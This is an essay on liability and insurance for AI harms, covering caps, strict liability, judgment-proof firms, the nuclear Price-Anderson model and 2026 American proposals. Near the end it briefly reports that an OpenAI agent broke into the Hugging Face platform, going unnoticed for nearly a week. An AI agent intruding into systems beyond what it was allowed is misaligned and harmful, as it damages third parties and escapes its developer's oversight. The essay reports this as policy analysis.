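Many insurers already cover AI unintentionally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which most of the risk from AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight, falls under existing cyber, professional and general liability policies. Insurers call this "silent" cover because the policies do not mention AI and the premiums do not reflect it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market, and the co-authors include employees of insurers and of AI developers.

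Insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI, which leaves some businesses without cover they may have thought they had. AI-specific policies are also appearing, but Trout and colleagues call them early and inconsistent. They think insurers could offer a large company cover running into billions by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and agrees on standards.

The exclusions don't show that insurers need a cap, because insurers are adding them to policies that generally had limits already. Insurers could know the most each policy would pay and still excluded AI, so a known maximum was not enough to keep them in the market.

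Trout and colleagues describe different difficulties. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Agents' capabilities have also improved faster than their reliability. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

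A cap on each operator's liability would do little to protect insurers from a failure that affects many operators at once. If ten thousand operators each owed €2 million after the same failure, their insurers would face claims of €20 billion. An insurer can protect itself by limiting how many of its customers depend on one model. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model. They also propose testing an AI system before insuring it and using its scores, in place of a claims history, to estimate how likely accidents are.

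The same report has mixed evidence on whether operators need insurance before they will use AI. In surveys it cites, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed adoption because they worried about errors and malfunctions, and more than 90% wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI. Yet companies' spending on such systems grew by over 300% in 2025. Businesses evidently deploy AI without the cover they say they want. They might be less willing under uncapped strict liability, because for much of the harm their systems cause today, a claimant must prove fault or a defect.

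No private insurer would sell a policy large enough to cover the most extreme losses, such as those from an AI-assisted biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure. For these losses, Trout and colleagues suggest special arrangements, which might include a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, government backstops and separate liability rules. Parliament's €2 million cap was meant for much smaller accidents.

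### When strict liability costs its beneficiaries too much

Insurance can also be an argument against strict liability itself. Geistfeld (2026), who leads work on AI liability for the American Law Institute, objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the common argument for strict liability ignores the cost of compensating victims through liability insurance. Its proponents say companies selling AI should be strictly liable because victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect in an opaque AI system.

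A passenger in a driverless taxi may already have health insurance that pays for treatment after a crash. If the taxi company becomes strictly liable, it buys insurance that covers the same medical bills and adds the premium to its fares, so the passenger pays twice to insure against one injury. Strict liability may also make the company more careful, but if the extra safety is worth €3 a year to the passenger and the duplicated insurance costs €5, the passenger is €2 worse off. Geistfeld argues that strict liability could in this way harm the people it is supposed to protect, even if it reduces accidents.

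This argument is about which liability rule to choose. It favours fault-based liability wherever the extra insurance costs more than the extra safety is worth, but it gives little support to a cap. Most of the duplication comes from ordinary medical bills far below €2 million, which a capped operator would still have to pay. The cap would reduce the largest claims, where a victim's own insurance is most likely to fall short, for example on decades of care or lost earnings. A legislature that wanted to avoid duplication could reduce damages by the amount the victim's own insurer had paid.

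The argument is also weaker in Europe than in the United States. Where public health and social insurers can recover their spending from the operator, higher liability premiums partly replace social contributions, and the main waste is the cost of passing claims between insurers. Also, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot doesn't necessarily pay for the operator's insurance through higher prices. Bystanders like this would get the compensation and any extra safety, while the operator's customers would pay most of the premium.

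## Safety incentives, insolvent firms and the nuclear model

The extra safety that strict liability brings depends on how much an accident would cost the firm that could have prevented it. Economists usually assume that a firm takes a precaution if it costs less than the damages the firm expects to avoid. A cap lowers those damages but not the price of the precaution.

### What care saves a firm

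Suppose a firm runs an autonomous traffic management system with a 2% chance each year of causing a pile-up that costs €50 million. The firm could cut the risk to 1% by spending €300,000 a year on testing and supervision. This would reduce the average yearly loss by €500,000, from €1 million to €500,000, so the precaution is worth taking. If the firm is strictly liable for the whole loss, it receives the full saving and has good reason to spend the €300,000.

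Under a €2 million cap, the firm expects to pay €40,000 a year without the extra care and €20,000 with it, so it would spend €300,000 to save €20,000. Because the extra care lowers the risk by one percentage point, the saving is 1% of the cap, and the cap would have to reach €30 million before the care paid for itself.

A lower cap is enough under fault-based liability if a careful firm owes nothing, because taking care then removes the whole 2% risk of paying damages instead of halving it. Care pays for itself once the cap reaches €15 million, because 2% of €15 million is €300,000, the cost of taking care.

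That result requires courts to know how much care a firm should have taken. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) warn that courts may find this hard to judge for AI systems, and see strict liability as having the advantage that courts don't need to judge it. They also observe that strict liability usually comes with limits on the type or amount of damages, and that victims who want more must bring a second claim based on fault.

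Allowing negligence claims alongside capped strict liability can restore much of the incentive that the cap removes. Suppose the firm owes up to €2 million without fault, and the other €48 million if victims prove that it was careless. Taking care then reduces its expected strict liability by €20,000, and its expected negligence liability by €960,000 multiplied by the victims' chance of proving carelessness. Care pays for itself once that chance exceeds about 29%. The 2020 draft left it unclear whether victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims, so the draft's effect on safety was also unclear.

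Liability also affects how much risky activity a firm undertakes. Suppose the traffic system brings in €100,000 a year before safety spending and damages, and benefits nobody else. Even with the extra care, it would cause average losses of €500,000, so a firm liable for all of these losses would shut it down. Under the €2 million cap, the firm expects to pay only €40,000 in damages, so it keeps the system running without the extra care.

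Critics therefore call a cap a subsidy for dangerous activities, an objection that Buiten and colleagues quote from Wagner. The subsidy also grows with the danger. In the example, the cap relieves the firm of €960,000 in expected liability each year if it skips the extra care, but only €480,000 if it takes that care. A firm whose worst possible accident costs €1 million gets no subsidy from the cap.

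Supporters of caps can reply that many AI systems benefit people who never pay for them. If the traffic system prevented hundreds of ordinary crashes, full liability might lead the firm to withdraw it even though it made the roads safer. Buiten and colleagues accept that strict liability can discourage useful innovation, and suggest that this strengthens the case for government support. Grants can be directed to the systems with the largest benefits, unlike a cap, which gives the most help to systems whose losses exceed it by the most.

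Faure and Shu Li criticize caps more directly. They warn that a cap can harm both compensation and deterrence, and point out that compulsory insurance does not require one.

Fines, lost customers and bad publicity also give firms reasons to be careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces add more to the effect of liability when accidents are small or involve a firm's own products, and do less to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders. A low cap therefore harms safety most where potential victims are bystanders and potential losses are very large.

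### Firms that cannot pay

The example so far assumes that the firm could pay €50 million. If it has only €10 million in assets, it can lose no more than that. Removing the €2 million cap then raises the amount it saves by taking care from €20,000 to €100,000 a year, but the firm still has no financial reason to spend €300,000.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed firms with too few assets to pay the damages they may owe. These judgment-proof firms have too little reason to take care, and little reason to buy insurance for losses they would never have to pay. A larger company can deliberately create the same problem by putting a risky system into a subsidiary with few assets.

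The bankruptcy of Character.AI, an American company whose users talk to chatbot characters, shows how people with injury claims can face a company with limited assets. Families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). When the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it had more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million baseline bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

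The lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". People with unpaid injury claims against a bankrupt company usually rank behind its secured lenders. Once a company's debts exceed its assets, a larger damages award costs its owners nothing more.

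Compulsory insurance can give a judgment-proof firm a reason to take care if the premium depends on its precautions. Before the insurer's expenses and profit, full cover for the traffic firm would cost €1 million a year without the extra care and €500,000 with it. If the insurer can tell whether the firm takes the extra care, the firm saves €500,000 a year in premiums by taking it, even though it could not have paid the damages itself.

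The insurance cover must also be large enough. With €10 million of its own at stake, the firm needs about €20 million of cover before the €300,000 precaution pays for itself. If it carried a legal minimum of €2 million, the precaution would save it only €120,000, even if the premium reflected the risk perfectly.

Insurance makes the problem worse if the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the firm takes care. A fully insured firm then saves nothing by taking care, whereas an uninsured one still has its €10 million to protect. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it with inspections, safety conditions and deductibles, which leave the first part of each loss with the firm.

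These tools often fail. Inspections cost money, and insurers without a long claims record may not know which precautions work. Trout also reports that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

A duty to insure also fails if nobody sells the cover, which is a real concern given the retreat by insurers that Allen (2026) describes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Faure and Li would let firms offer bank guarantees, bonds or adequate reserves instead. They note that BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but could pay enormous damages from its own resources. They add that a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, does not necessarily threaten its operator with insolvency.

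### From the operator to the developer

A firm that runs a traffic system may be unable to fix a software flaw that the developer could fix. The caps the European Parliament proposed in 2020 applied only to operators, but a developer that kept supplying updates and data could have counted as a backend operator and had its own liability capped.

In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) argue that backend operators help create AI systems and should be strictly liable whether or not a system is high-risk. Frontend operators have less influence over a highly autonomous system, though they can still cause accidents by failing to maintain or update it. If so, capping backend operators' liability harms safety more than capping frontend operators' liability, but the 2020 draft gave both the same caps.

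A developer that was not an operator could still have faced a recourse claim, in which the operator pays the victims and then seeks the money from whoever made the defective system. Because an operator can recover only what it has paid, capping the victims' claim against the operator at €2 million also caps the operator's claim against the developer at that amount.

Such a developer would therefore bear most of the €50 million only if the victims sued it themselves under product liability law. Suppose the developer would have to pay for the €300,000 precaution, and that taking it would not affect the victims' chance of winning. Leaving recourse aside, the precaution would save the developer money only if victims won in at least 60% of cases.

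Dividing responsibility can weaken incentives even without a cap. If the developer and the operator each bear half of the €50 million, the developer saves €250,000 by taking the precaution, which is less than the precaution costs. A contract could move the whole loss to the developer, but then the operator would have no reason to be careful.

Buiten and colleagues show that this problem is general. When preventing an accident requires care from every firm involved, and courts cannot tell which firm was careless, splitting the victims' losses among the firms does not induce enough care. Inducing it might require punitive damages, which make firms pay more than the harm they caused. Parliament's caps would have limited liability instead.

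### How the United States covers nuclear accidents

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophes costing many billions, far above a €2 million cap or the limit of an ordinary insurance policy. One proposal for such losses borrows from the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on liability for nuclear accidents. Congress passed it in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors without limits on what they might owe.

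The Act requires two layers of funding. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, all operators of large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% for legal costs. They pay this in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total roughly $16 billion.

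Liability for the accident is capped at that total. Congress has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate victims fully, but the Act sets no money aside for this. In the most serious accidents, operators give up most of their usual defences, which makes their liability strict in practice. The operator's insurance also covers other firms that might be liable, such as the reactor's designer.

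The second layer gives operators a reason to watch one another, because each must help pay for the others' accidents. They do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares safety advice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that the institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the federal regulator.

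No American accident has reached the cap. Claims and legal costs from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 came to about $71 million, which insurers paid from the first layer of coverage. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times what the American scheme could provide.

Nuclear law does not always cap liability. Japan and Germany make reactor operators liable without limit, but require a fixed amount of financial security. Unlimited liability alone does not ensure that an operator can pay. After the Fukushima accident, the plant's owner could meet the claims only with government support.

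### Trout's proposal for AI developers

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes making developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. This liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue the businesses that used the model. It would also be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

Trout defends the cap by comparing it with what firms can pay. A developer with $5 billion in assets cannot pay $100 billion in damages, even if it legally owes that much. A cap well above the firm's expected ability to pay, combined with compulsory insurance, could therefore make more money available to victims than unlimited liability without insurance. This reasoning does not support a €2 million cap on a firm with €10 million in assets, which could pay five times the cap without any insurance.

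Trout also argues that raising the cap would eventually stop improving safety. If the cap were far above, say, $200 billion, developers would be unlikely to take more care and would instead scale back their activity. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that the wider benefits of advanced AI justify keeping them affordable. Exclusive liability would reduce costs further by limiting litigation and sparing insurers from covering several firms for the same event.

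Trout also expects insurance to improve developers' judgement. The firms that grow fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for the risk before an accident happens. No insurer could cover such losses alone, so insurers would probably pool their money. They would then have less reason to undercut one another and more reason to fund safety research together.

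The later article on regulation by insurance develops this idea. Trout would rather require a few major developers to insure catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together, than impose a broad duty to buy small amounts of cover. Parliament's 2020 draft, with its €2 million of compulsory cover for injuries, was closer to the broad duty.

### Objections to the nuclear model

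High premiums do not make a cap necessary. A legislature could require developers to carry $50 billion of cover and leave liability above that unlimited, as some countries do on a smaller scale for motor accidents. A cap at that level would make little difference to a developer with few other assets. It would most benefit one owned by a company worth trillions, which could pay far more.

The subsidy objection applies here too. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Price-Anderson subsidy was worth about $600,000 per reactor per year, which is small compared with the cost of running a reactor. But that estimate depended on decades of engineering studies of reactor accidents. Nobody has a comparable basis for estimating what a cap would be worth to an AI developer.

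Reactors are also easier to insure and supervise than AI models. Each one stands in a known place, needs a licence and changes slowly, so an inspector's findings remain useful for some time. An AI developer may release a new model every few months, and thousands of businesses may use it in ways the developer never tested. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anyone can copy and alter the model.

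Nuclear law makes the operator of a reactor, who controls how it runs, exclusively liable. Trout would instead give exclusive liability to the AI developer, who resembles the reactor's manufacturer. That makes sense if a model acts largely on its own. But if only the developer could be sued, a business would have less reason to hesitate before connecting an unreliable model to a power grid.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues for fuller liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil notes that a developer cannot pay for the worst catastrophes and that courts might not survive to hear the case, so the threat of damages afterwards cannot deter developers from risking them. Weil proposes strict liability for dangerous AI development, with punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones.

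Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million that the developer would not bear because it could not pay the damages. The same flaw has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a smaller accident that the developer could pay for. An extra $1 billion in damages for the smaller accident would add the missing $10 million to the developer's expected costs. A cap below $1 billion that covered punitive damages would prevent this.

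The proposal works only if the smaller accident is likely to come first. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and the Supreme Court has said such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Some developers could not pay the extra $1 billion either, so Weil, like Trout, wants compulsory insurance.

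Much of the disagreement over a cap of hundreds of billions is about Trout's claim that higher liability would make developers do less without making them more careful. For advanced AI, doing less may be the most effective way to be careful. A developer that delays a powerful model until it has better safeguards reduces the risk by doing less. If the prospect of larger damages would cause such a delay, a cap makes a catastrophe more likely.

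### American proposals in 2026

American interest in liability grew in 2026 after AI agents caused harm that their developers had not intended. In one case, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. After this incident, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American law already has a suitable rule, strict liability for unusually dangerous activities. Judges developed that rule, and it has no general cap.

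Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that by October the Trump administration had also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. If a developer would be liable for a customer's legal or medical service anyway, for example, it might prefer to offer that service itself. A cap would reduce these side effects by making liability cheaper, but it would also reduce the incentive for safety.

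The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Whether the draft caps that liability is unconfirmed. If Congress enacted such a law without mentioning amounts, ordinary American damages rules would probably apply. These set no overall maximum, although many states cap some kinds of damages, such as punitive damages.
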